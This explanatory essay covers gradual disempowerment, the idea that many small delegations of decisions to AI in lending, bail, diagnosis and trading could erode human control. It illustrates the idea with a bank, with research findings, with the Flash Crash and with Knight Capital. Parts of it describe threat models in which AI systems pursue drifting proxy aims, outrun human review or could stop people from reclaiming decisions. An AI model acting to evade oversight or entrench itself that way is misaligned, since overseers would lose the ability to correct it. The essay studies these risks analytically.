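# How AI systems could displace human judgement in economic and social decisions

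## What the argument claims and where it came from

Human judgement is displaced when machines in effect make decisions that people used to make, even if a person still signs them. Banks, employers, hospitals and government agencies already use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare or make decisions about people. Some researchers argue that enough of these changes, each sensible by itself, could cause people to lose control of their economies and institutions. No AI system would have to seize power for this to happen, and the loss would have no clear date. Since 2025 the usual name for this process has been gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them. The worry dates back to at least 1960.

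### One bank, and the terms

Suppose a baker asks a bank for £40,000 to fit out a second shop. A loan officer reads the baker's accounts, visits the premises and decides whether to lend the money, and at what rate. The officer uses judgement when no rule settles that decision. She weighs a poor year's takings against the new housing estate going up nearby, with some idea of what the bank's lending is for.

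Now the bank buys a system that scores applications and lets it decide all loans under £50,000. The bank has delegated these decisions, meaning that it has handed them over while keeping, at least on paper, the power to take them back. A person's influence is the difference their wishes make to what happens. The officer loses influence over lending when her opinion no longer changes which loans the bank makes. The directors keep theirs as long as a new instruction from the board would actually change the lending, and they could lose it while keeping all their legal authority.

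In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition of intent alignment covers the system's motives, but not its knowledge or ability. Suppose the system turns the baker down because it has wrongly inferred that the bank wants to get out of the food trade. It still counts as aligned, because it was trying to do what the bank wanted. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system, and even less clear what it means for a person to "want" something.

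The operator here is the bank. A system aligned with the bank need not serve the interests of the baker, or of a town in which every lender has bought a similar system. This gap between the operator's interests and those of the people affected matters a great deal to the argument. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped to develop the idea of gradual disempowerment, by calling the idea's central claim slightly counterintuitive. The claim is that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully follow the groups that operate them.

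The bank can hand over its lending to different degrees:

- The machine advises. It produces a score, and the officer decides.
- The machine decides subject to veto. The loan goes out unless an officer stops it within, say, a day.
- The machine decides alone. Nobody looks at single cases, and the officers see monthly totals.

Replacing a machine's advice with a decision that the loan officer can veto reverses what happens when she does nothing. If the machine only advises, a loan is refused when she never opens the file, but if she holds a veto, the loan is granted. Both arrangements count as human oversight, meaning that a person can check, correct or stop an automated decision. The bank's rules, though, may not reflect what happens in practice. If an officer has ninety seconds per file and accepts every recommendation, the machine is in effect deciding alone, even though its official role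 is to advise.

### The premises

In its general form the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems come to make many decisions better, faster or more cheaply than people do. The bank's system scores an application in a second, and its borrowers default less often than the officer's.
2. Competition rewards delegation. A bank that keeps its officers lends more slowly and at higher cost, and loses customers to banks that do not.
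3. Speed and opacity weaken checking. Loans go out faster than anyone can review them. Opacity is the condition in which the people affected by a decision, or responsible for it, cannot find out the reasons for it, so reviewing a loan achieves little even when there is time.
4. The systems' aims depart from what people want. The bank's system pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal: repayment within three years, for example, in place of lending that does the borrower and the town some good.
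5. The change becomes irreversible. The officers have left, the bank's rivals and regulators have rebuilt their own work around automated lending, and nobody can afford to go back. The term for a state of affairs that people can no longer reverse in practice is lock-in.

From these it follows that people lose influence over their economies and institutions for good, although nobody chose that outcome.

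Most economists would accept the claims about performance and competition for any successful machine, and those claims are not alarming on their own. The danger comes after people hand over decisions. If they could still check the systems properly, they would notice the aims drifting and correct them. Even if they noticed late, they could recover if they were able to take the decisions back. A critic therefore needs to refute only one step to block the full conclusion, but if that step fails in some industries and holds in others, a smaller version of the problem remains.

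*Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the steps as a scenario in chronological order. First, a financial firm deploys trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. Competitors copy these early adopters because they succeed. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets. Government officials find that they do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Signs that the systems are pursuing something slightly different from what is good for people appear only after that. The ordering is not based on data, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any version of the scenario is.

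### Forecasts and values

The claims about competition, checking and irreversibility are empirical forecasts. Researchers can measure whether automated lenders take market share, how many automated decisions people review, and how often firms that automated have returned to human judgement.

The claim about performance is also a forecast, but the word "better" involves a value judgement. A bank that counts only defaults will judge the system better than its officers sooner than a bank that also counts the sound businesses it carried through a bad year. The claim about aims also combines fact and value judgement. What a system optimises is a matter of fact, but deciding whether that is "what people want" requires choosing whose wants count when the bank, the baker and the town disagree.

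The largest value judgement, that the loss of control would be bad, is not in the numbered list. People hold it for different reasons. Some value control for what it secures, and expect people who cannot steer their institutions to end up worse off. Their objection depends on the claim about departing aims, because they would see little to regret if machines went on serving people well. Others think people ought to run their own affairs even where a machine would run them well, so they could drop the claim about aims and still object.

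80,000 Hours list among the objections the view that disempowerment might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. They can imagine people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage and fundamentally control, and humanity one day willingly ceding the future to successors it considers worthy. But they worry about a handover that nobody intended and few would endorse. Consent therefore matters as well as results, and it is hard to establish when the change happens through many separate decisions, such as those on individual loans.

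### Wiener and the problem of speed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made most of the argument about speed, and a good part of the argument about aims, in his 1960 paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that machines like the checkers programs of his day escape the completely effective control of their makers. These programs adjusted their own strategy from the record of past games, and after ten to twenty hours of play they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener was answering a common view that people can always step in and change a machine's course, because nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put into it. His conclusion is true only in a limited sense, since a programmer who loses every game can still switch the machine off.

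Wiener's argument about time is much stronger. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build eventually, but this may not happen until the machine has finished its task, when criticism can no longer correct anything. Human control depends on feedback. A person sees what is happening, compares it with what he wants, and acts. The owner of a very fast machine can switch it off, but he does not know when to do so. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles are sound but he gets no signals from them about their position, so he cannot stand up.

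Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. The factory can bankrupt its owner by making too many unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A lending system could bankrupt a bank in the same way by making loans that all go bad in one recession.

The factory has also done exactly what its owner asked. If a machine runs too fast for people to interfere, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He feared the same problem in war, where a machine that learned from war games with the wrong scoring rules might win on points at the cost of national survival.

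The article gives no reason why an owner who saw the danger would carry on. It mentions business competition only as an example of a game for which nobody has a complete theory. Later writers added the idea that a cautious owner would lose out to rivals.

### Weizenbaum and the problem of judgement

In 1955 Joseph Weizenbaum joined General Electric to help automate cheque processing for the Bank of America. The system, ERMA, read magnetic characters printed along the bottom of each cheque. Americans were writing eight billion cheques a year by 1952, up from four billion in 1943, according to *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023). Reading cheques takes hardly any judgement, but Weizenbaum later wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It worked mostly by turning the user's own sentences into questions, and he was startled and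 disturbed by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum separates judgement from calculation. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, he refused to use the word "judgment" for what computers do, because a computer's decision is a logical process with only one possible outcome. According to SSRC's summary of the book, deciding is a computational activity that someone can eventually program, while choosing comes from judgement and includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In these terms, the loan officer decides when she applies the bank's limit on debt, and chooses when she exceeds it because she trusts the baker.

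The distinction is dated as a description of machines. Many current AI systems pick their outputs partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, though this randomness hardly amounts to judgement either. The distinction holds up better as a claim about what people should hand over to computers, which is how Weizenbaum mainly used it. He wrote that computers might reach correct decisions in court or in psychiatry, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

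John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, read the book as denying that computers could ever reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, rejected that reading. He saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer might attain, although he expected that intelligence to remain alien to some human affairs because computers learn about the world differently from people. He did confirm his view that some tasks should not be given to computers. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that treatment by a machine would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects.

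McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed about whether a good result is all that anyone can ask of a decision. McCarthy's reasoning implies that a baker whom the system correctly refuses has no grounds for complaint, while Weizenbaum's implies that she can still object that nobody considered her case. Better software does not settle this disagreement, so evidence that machines decide more accurately addresses the concerns of only some of the people who worry about displacement.

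Weizenbaum also anticipated some of the practical claims. In a 1972 article that Berry quotes, he warned that once no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has a basis for challenging it. In a passage from his 1976 book that the writer Nicholas Carr picked out on the website Edge, he wrote that a computer becomes indispensable to any structure once it is thoroughly enmeshed in it. Christiano went much further on the podcast AXRP in 2021. He argued that after people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the system they have built could stop them from trying.

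### The versions of 2019, 2021 and 2025

Researchers on AI risk then combined these warnings into a single account of how people might lose control. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that machine learning would favour easily measured goals until human reasoning could no longer steer society. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described scenarios in which competition drives companies to automate their management and humanity eventually dies out, without any single person or machine causing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that even incremental advances in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and states as machines replace human labour and thought.

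The idea had reached general news by October 2026. On 19 October, CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, in which researchers urge people to prepare for gradual disempowerment now and one of them calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

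## Why people and firms hand decisions to machines

A bank might hand its lending decisions to a machine because the machine makes them better, or because rival banks have already done so and are taking its customers. Better decisions alone are a weak explanation, because simple formulas matched or beat expert judgement for half a century while most of the experts kept making the decisions. Competition explains more, but how quickly it pushes firms to delegate depends on how much they gain from doing so, and most firms so far report small gains.

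### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting such things as whether a patient will recover or a parolee will reoffend. A clinician reads the person's file, perhaps interviews them, and forms an opinion. A statistical method combines the facts by a fixed rule that a clerk could apply, such as adding up points. The few studies that existed in 1954 tended to favour the rule. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later passage in which Meehl wrote that research since then had overwhelmingly found the same. He said that no more than 5% of 136 studies showed the clinician's informal method to be more accurate.

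That count comes from a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies. Meehl's summary makes the result sound more one-sided than it was. According to course notes from the University of Minnesota, 63 studies favoured the mechanical method, 65 found the two about equal and 8 favoured the clinicians. Training and experience had no measurable effect on the gap. Interviews widened the gap from an effect size of 0.07 to 0.2 (both small), presumably because vivid impressions crowd out duller facts. In the eight studies that favoured the clinicians, they had usually received extra data.

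The 65 draws matter as much as the 63 wins, because a bank that cares about costs will choose a formula over a loan officer even when the two are equally accurate.

Later reviews are less favourable to machines. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate than the practitioners. For medical diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded from a limited number of studies that prediction rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement. Where a rule missed fewer cases of disease, it generally raised more false alarms.

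Part of the variation may come from feedback, since people can correct their forecasts only if they find out how earlier ones turned out. Research on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is consistent with this. US courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants, and it uses over 130 undisclosed variables. Yet according to *Psychological AI*, it predicted no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Other researchers then repeated the comparison with several changes, most importantly that they stopped telling participants after each guess whether it was right. This time the algorithm did substantially better than people, Yale Scientific reported, and the gap was widest for violent crime, where participants kept overestimating the risk. Judges work under conditions more like the second experiment,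 because they find out what a defendant went on to do only two years later, if at all.

### Bail and breast screening

A US judge who sets bail has to predict what a defendant will do if released before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used New York City records to test whether machine learning could predict this better than judges. Nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court, so a naive comparison would have to guess the outcome whenever the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed.

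The researchers got around much of this because cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and had the algorithm pick the riskiest for detention until it was jailing as many people as a strict judge would. Then they compared the results with the strict judge's own.

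A digest of the 2017 working paper by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance reports that, with the same number of people in jail, the algorithm's choices could cut missed court dates by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1%. Alternatively, the courts could jail 42% fewer people with no rise in missed court dates. These results come from simulations on past cases, and no court released anyone based on them. In a real court, judges would also override the algorithm, and defendants' lawyers would learn how it works.

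Medicine has the better experiments. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system sent each scan to either one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

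Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. Slightly fewer cancers surfaced between screenings with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it), but the difference could be due to chance, so the trial shows only that AI did no worse on that measure. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

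The radiologists still made the diagnosis, and at least one of them read each scan. The machine determined how much human attention the scan would get. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that works alone, detecting diabetic eye disease with no specialist checking its readings. In 900 people, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease, which met the targets agreed in advance for the US regulator.

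Another trial in the review gives hospitals a reason to remove the doctor altogether. Physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and some without. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors evidently made little use of what it could have told them. This was only one trial, it involved no patients, and the model is now several generations old. But if later trials with better models show the same pattern, hospitals that keep doctors in charge will have to explain why they accept lower scores.

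### The case that displacement is an improvement

These results support a serious objection to the whole argument. If machines decide better, displacing human judgement is good for the people affected. Anyone who wants judges to keep deciding bail alone has to tell thousands of defendants that they will be jailed, with no gain in court attendance, so that a person can make the decision. A woman whose cancer the second procedure would have caught has a similar complaint. Weizenbaum's reply, that some decisions rest on grounds no human should accept, is much harder to defend to her than to a patient of machine psychotherapy.

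The objection holds for these cases on the outcomes that were measured, but it may not hold for goals that nobody measured. A judge might detain a defendant who has threatened a witness, even though he is sure to return to court. In a dataset of missed court dates, that decision looks like a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged the problem and checked whether their results also held for violent crime and racial disparity. Bail in New York was also an unusually favourable case for an algorithm, because state law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back. Few decisions have a goal that a legislature has narrowed to one measurable event, and the baker's bank has no such goal to work from.

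Even the Swedish trial leaves gaps. Sánchez points out that none of its published analyses measured overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient) or deaths from breast cancer. Finding more cancers usually helps, but it could also lead to more unnecessary treatment.

The evidence is also biased towards decisions that are easy to test. Researchers can score a forecast when the event is easy to record and happens soon, as with a loan default or a missed court date. They have no comparable test for whether a town should close a school or a company should leave a country. Those decisions also involve forecasts, but much of the work is deciding what to aim for and what to give up. In each of the tests above, people had made those choices before the machine started.

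The evidence supports the claim about performance for repeated forecasts with recorded outcomes, and it makes a blanket refusal to delegate hard to defend. It is much weaker evidence that a society would be better off delegating all such decisions. A hospital can check this year's AI against cancer registries because people still choose what the registries record, and they can still switch the AI off. The argument about lost control is about what happens when people can no longer do these things, and a trial of a single system in working institutions cannot test that.

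### Competition and the order of steps

Formulas had been matching or beating clinicians since before 1954, yet the clinicians Meehl studied did not hand over their work, which is a reason to doubt that accuracy drives delegation. According to the University of Minnesota notes, many practitioners did not know the research or found formulas dehumanising, while others insisted that their patient was an individual or believed they knew something the formula did not. They also had little competitive pressure to change, because a psychologist who ignored the formula rarely lost a patient to one who used it.

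Banks are more exposed, since losing borrowers to automated lenders pushes them to automate too. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Such a process tends to reach the same result no matter which people, firms or machines carry out which steps.

His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agnostic about its agents because, although whoever is in front chooses the group's path, different people can take the front without changing where the group ends up.

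Lending decisions would end up with machines whether existing banks automated their lending or new automated banks drove them out. The result would be the same whether the first bank to automate was large or small, and whether it started with mortgages or business loans. Critch makes the same point with several versions of his Production Web, a story in which companies automate until people can no longer stop them. The versions differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

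In Critch's account, such a process is robust because a control loop corrects departures from its path. A thermostat is a simple control loop that turns on the heating when an open window cools the room. Competition works the same way on automation, because firms that resist automating lose customers. Critch cautions against treating the process itself as an agent with wishes.

Persuading one bank to keep its loan officers achieves little if its customers leave. Critch observes that it is sometimes easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it. For banks, the equivalent could be a rule requiring every lender to have an officer review business loans above a certain size, so that no bank is put at a disadvantage by doing so alone. Critch still wants AI systems and companies to have strong preferences against pushing people aside, but he thinks easing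 competitive pressure is arguably necessary too. He leaves open how much pressure would be tolerable in any given industry.

The concept does not show that the loop is strong. Critch points to how easy his stories are to imagine, which is weak evidence. He also notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that it probably works differently across industries. Research on industrial robots modestly supports his view. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) cite several studies in which firms that adopted robots later gained jobs and profits on average, and they note that firms without robots may have declined as a result. They add that this association does not show that the robots caused the growth.

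### How much the size of the advantage matters

Some arithmetic shows how much rides on the strength of the loop. Suppose that banks that delegate make 5% of all business loans. The odds of delegated to non-delegated lending are then 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose also that these odds grow by a fixed factor *f* each year. If delegated lending grows by 5% a year while the rest stands still, *f* is 1.05. After *t* years the odds are:

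odds = (1/19) × *f*^*t*

A 95% share means odds of 19 to 1, which is 361 times the starting odds. The time to reach that share is the logarithm of 361 divided by the logarithm of *f*.

| Yearly growth factor of the odds | Years from 5% to 50% | Years from 5% to 95% | Share after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 296 | 592 | 5.5% |
| 1.05 | 60 | 121 | 8% |
| 1.1 | 31 | 62 | 12% |
| 1.3 | 11 | 22 | 42% |
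| 2 | 4 | 8 | 98% |

At a factor of 1.05, the change takes 121 years, which is longer than most companies or banking laws last and would give several generations of voters time to change their minds about it. At 1.3, it takes 22 years, and a loan officer who started work at the beginning would see nearly all of it. Competition rewards delegation in both cases, so whether this should alarm anyone depends on the size of the factor. If customers disliked automated lenders enough, the factor would fall below 1 and delegation would decline.

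A fixed factor is unrealistic. Banks will copy successful rivals, which speeds up the shift, while regulators and loyal customers slow it down. The advantage may also grow. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) argues in *AI and the Economy* that AI is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, and that it often improves with data and use, so firms with better systems may pull further ahead. If the factor stays at 1.05 for ten years and then jumps to 1.3, the delegating banks have only 8% of the market after the first decade but reach 95% after about 31 years. Their share after the first decade would be the same if the factor never rose, so slow early adoption is poor evidence about the later pace.

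### What firms have delegated so far

Columbia University's school of public affairs reports that 88% of organisations use AI but that 81% have seen no measurable effect (Columbia SIPA, 2026). It also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in which companies put their productivity gain from AI in 2025 at 1.8%, though revenue data suggested a smaller gain. If 1.8% were the whole advantage of delegating firms, and all of it turned into faster growth, they would grow by a factor of 1.018 a year relative to other firms, and their share would take 330 years to rise from 5% to 95%. This estimate is crude because the survey averages over many companies rather than comparing those that delegate with those that do not, and because some uses of AI, such as drafting emails, are not delegation. Still, such a small gain is hard to reconcile with strong competitive pressure to automate in 2025.

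The use of AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, measures delegation more closely than the use of AI in general. Agent use remained below 10% in nearly all business functions, according to Stanford University AI Index figures cited in Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Armstrong and Shah's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) interviewed people responsible for AI at more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and property, and manufacturing between 2023 and 2025. Much of the work the companies gave to AI was preparatory, such as searching records, drafting marketing copy and writing up doctors' notes from recordings. Workers shifted from doing tasks to supervising the systems that did them, and people stayed "in the loop" in most uses. The researchers found no significant layoffs associated with the new tools.

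One technology company deliberately limited what it handed over to AI in its customer service system. A language model sorts each enquiry into a category, and an older, rule-based program sends a fixed answer for that category. The company did not let the model write replies because it could not predict exactly what the replies would contain.

Agents had begun to appear by the end of the study. One possible use was to quote an insurance price automatically from a customer's application, which would delegate a decision much like the baker's loan. Armstrong and Shah regarded the agents they saw as a small step beyond older office automation, in which a program handles routine cases and passes unusual ones to a person.

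They also found that similar companies made quite different choices about how to use the same technology, and that employees often had considerable freedom over whether and how to use it. This bears on Critch's argument, because there should have been less variety if competition were already forcing firms to make the same choices. Costs also slowed adoption, as finance departments started asking what the tools earned after about a year of generous experimental budgets.

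Armstrong and Shah say their sample leans towards slow change. Most of the companies were large and established, and the interviewees were often managers. Transformation could come from new firms that organise work completely differently. A study of existing banks would not include an automated lender that was about to take their customers, and Critch's process needs only one of the two routes.

### AI as normal technology

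The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect results like MIT's to continue for a long time. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, and rejects the picture of it as something like a separate species. "Normal" does not mean small, and their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says it does not mean mundane or predictable either.

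*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument about speed on three things that happen at different rates: researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. It puts the lag in safety-critical uses at decades, because institutions and regulators can change only so fast. High scores on tests and exams show that methods are improving, but they are weak evidence of how useful a product will be in a particular office. Part of the gap between scores and usefulness is due to poor reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposing that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. A lending system with an excellent average record is still hard to trust without supervision if it might accept an application one day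 and refuse the same application the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor think competition will instead encourage firms to keep AI systems under human control, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling these systems. A bank that removed its loan officers too early would lose money to more careful rivals. Competition would then discourage reckless delegation, at least when the mistakes show up in the firm's accounts soon enough to be traced to their cause. It protects much less against harms to others, such as a town where no lender will finance a second bakery.

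The surveys from 2025 and 2026 fit their forecast about speed better than a rapid version of the displacement argument. The MIT study also fits their prediction that people would move into supervision. But the study covers the first three years of generative AI at firms that would have moved slowly anyway. A decade at 8% of the market would also look much the same under either forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified the conditions for their framework. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that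 the speed of human and organisational change would limit the transformation more than the speed of progress in AI capabilities would. They also said that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose, which brings them closer to people who worry about displacement than the word "normal" suggests.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, wrongly infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the gradual arrival of its effects, because slow change can still be unprecedented in kind. This is unfair to their whole case, since they also argue that people will stay in control, but it is right that slowness alone does not prove continuity. Gradual disempowerment can take 121 years and still end with nobody able to change how loans are made.

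Slow adoption gives people more chances to notice and correct problems. How much this helps depends on whether the supervisors in these companies actually supervise, and the studies of adoption do not settle that question. The loan officer who has ninety seconds per file and accepts every recommendation would still count as a human in the loop in a survey.

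## Decisions made faster than people can review them

The loan officer has only ninety seconds per file because the machine produces decisions faster than she can read them. A fast system can also finish doing harm before anyone knows that something is wrong. Hiring more reviewers helps with a backlog of files but doesn't prevent harm that is over in seconds.

### Ten reviewers and 10,000 decisions

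Suppose a large lender's system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a proper review takes five minutes. One reviewer working eight hours without breaks can check 96 decisions, so the lender needs 105 reviewers to check everything. If each review took ninety seconds, it would need only 32, so a lender that wants to save money has a reason to shorten reviews.

If the lender employs ten reviewers, they see 960 of its 10,000 daily decisions, or 9.6%. If one decision in 1,000 is bad, the system makes ten bad decisions a day. The reviewers catch about one of them, and on roughly a third of days they catch none. This assumes that they recognise every bad decision they see, but reviewers often defer to the machine.

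The lender's business may grow while the team stays the same:

| Decisions a day | Share that ten reviewers see | Bad decisions a day | Bad decisions they see | Bad decisions they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 1 | about 1 | almost none |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 10 | about 1 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 0.96% | 100 | about 1 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.096% | 1,000 | about 1 | 999 |

In every row, the reviewers read 960 files a day and find about one mistake, so they cannot tell from their own work that they are missing more mistakes.

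Checking a random sample is still useful. In a month of 20 working days the team reads about 19,000 files and finds about 19 bad decisions, which is enough to estimate the error rate roughly and get the system fixed. But the fix comes too late for a baker whom the system wrongly refused last week, and a sample is likely to miss rare but disastrous mistakes. At 10,000 decisions a day, a one-in-100,000 mistake happens about every ten days, but the reviewers would see it only about once in 104 working days.

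The lender could instead send the team only the cases that the system flagged as doubtful. If half of the bad decisions were among those 960 cases, the reviewers would see five bad decisions a day instead of one. They would still miss every bad decision that the system did not flag. The Swedish breast-screening trial avoided that problem because at least one radiologist read every scan, which is possible only when there are enough radiologists.

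Governments have started to plan for this shortage of attention. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way groups of AI agents can fail.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their account starts with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the shares of 500 large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000.

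Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2.30 p.m. the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, which the company had carried out partly by hand, took more than five hours.

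High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding more than a few thousand at once, so between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 contracts. Their trading raised the total volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

By then few other buyers were left, and the fast traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price dropped another 1.7%.

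At 2.45 and 28 seconds an automatic safeguard at the exchange, called Stop Logic, halted E-mini trading for five seconds. It comes on when a cascade of automatic orders would move the price too far (for the E-mini, 6 index points, or about half a per cent). During the halt traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new opening price. Some of the selling pressure had eased and more buyers had appeared. The price soon began to rise, though the fund's algorithm was still selling six minutes later.

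Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and staff had to work out what had moved them. The data might be wrong, or there might have been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares. With so few real buyers, some orders were matched with placeholder quotes far from any sensible price, and shares changed hands for a penny or for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2.40 p.m.

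The fast traders' machines had not malfunctioned on 6 May. They were following their usual strategies on a day when the market could not cope with them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts on that day and the three days before, and classed 16 of the accounts as high-frequency traders. Together the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000, and the relationship between their trading and the price did not change significantly as the price fell. The paper does not estimate how much of the fall these traders caused.

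Nobody involved wanted a crash. A reviewer who checked the trades one by one would have seen mostly ordinary sales, because the feedback between the algorithm and the other traders was visible only in the market as a whole. A person can notice within four minutes that prices are falling, but the firms' staff faced Wiener's problem of knowing when to switch a fast machine off, because they were still looking for the reason after the E-mini had stopped falling.

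### Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital suffered heavy losses from a fault in its own system, without any complicated interaction between machines. According to the SEC (2013), on 1 August 2012 a botched software update triggered a defective function in the system that sent Knight's orders to the market. The system no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

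Speed made the loss large, but Knight's staff had a chance to prevent it. Before the market opened, another of the firm's systems had sent them 97 emails that mentioned the order system and identified an error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC also faulted the firm for lacking adequate automatic controls, such as one that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. A simple program could have detected that millions of orders were going out to fill 212 incoming orders, even though no person could have reviewed 1,500 orders a second.

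### Where a pause works

Stop Logic is a circuit breaker, a rule that halts a system automatically when a measurement passes a limit. It solves much of Wiener's problem because the owner no longer has to notice in time. People still use their judgement, but beforehand, when they choose what to measure and where to set the limit.

People who set limits on automated systems can choose them badly. In 2010 the US already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market, but the Flash Crash did not trigger them. Afterwards the SEC and the exchanges added breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. These covered the companies in the S&P 500 from June and about 1,000 companies from September.

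The effect of a pause also depends on who pauses. The halt in E-minis applied to everyone, so buyers and sellers could return together. When individual firms paused in the share market, they withdrew their offers to buy while other people's orders to sell kept arriving. Pausing made sense for each firm, but together the pauses helped to leave the market without buyers.

Financial markets suit circuit breakers unusually well. All E-mini trading goes through one exchange, which can stop it, and problems show up in the price within seconds. A five-minute halt does little damage. Exchanges can also cancel bad trades afterwards, although the staffs of the CFTC and SEC found that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled had made some firms less willing to trade.

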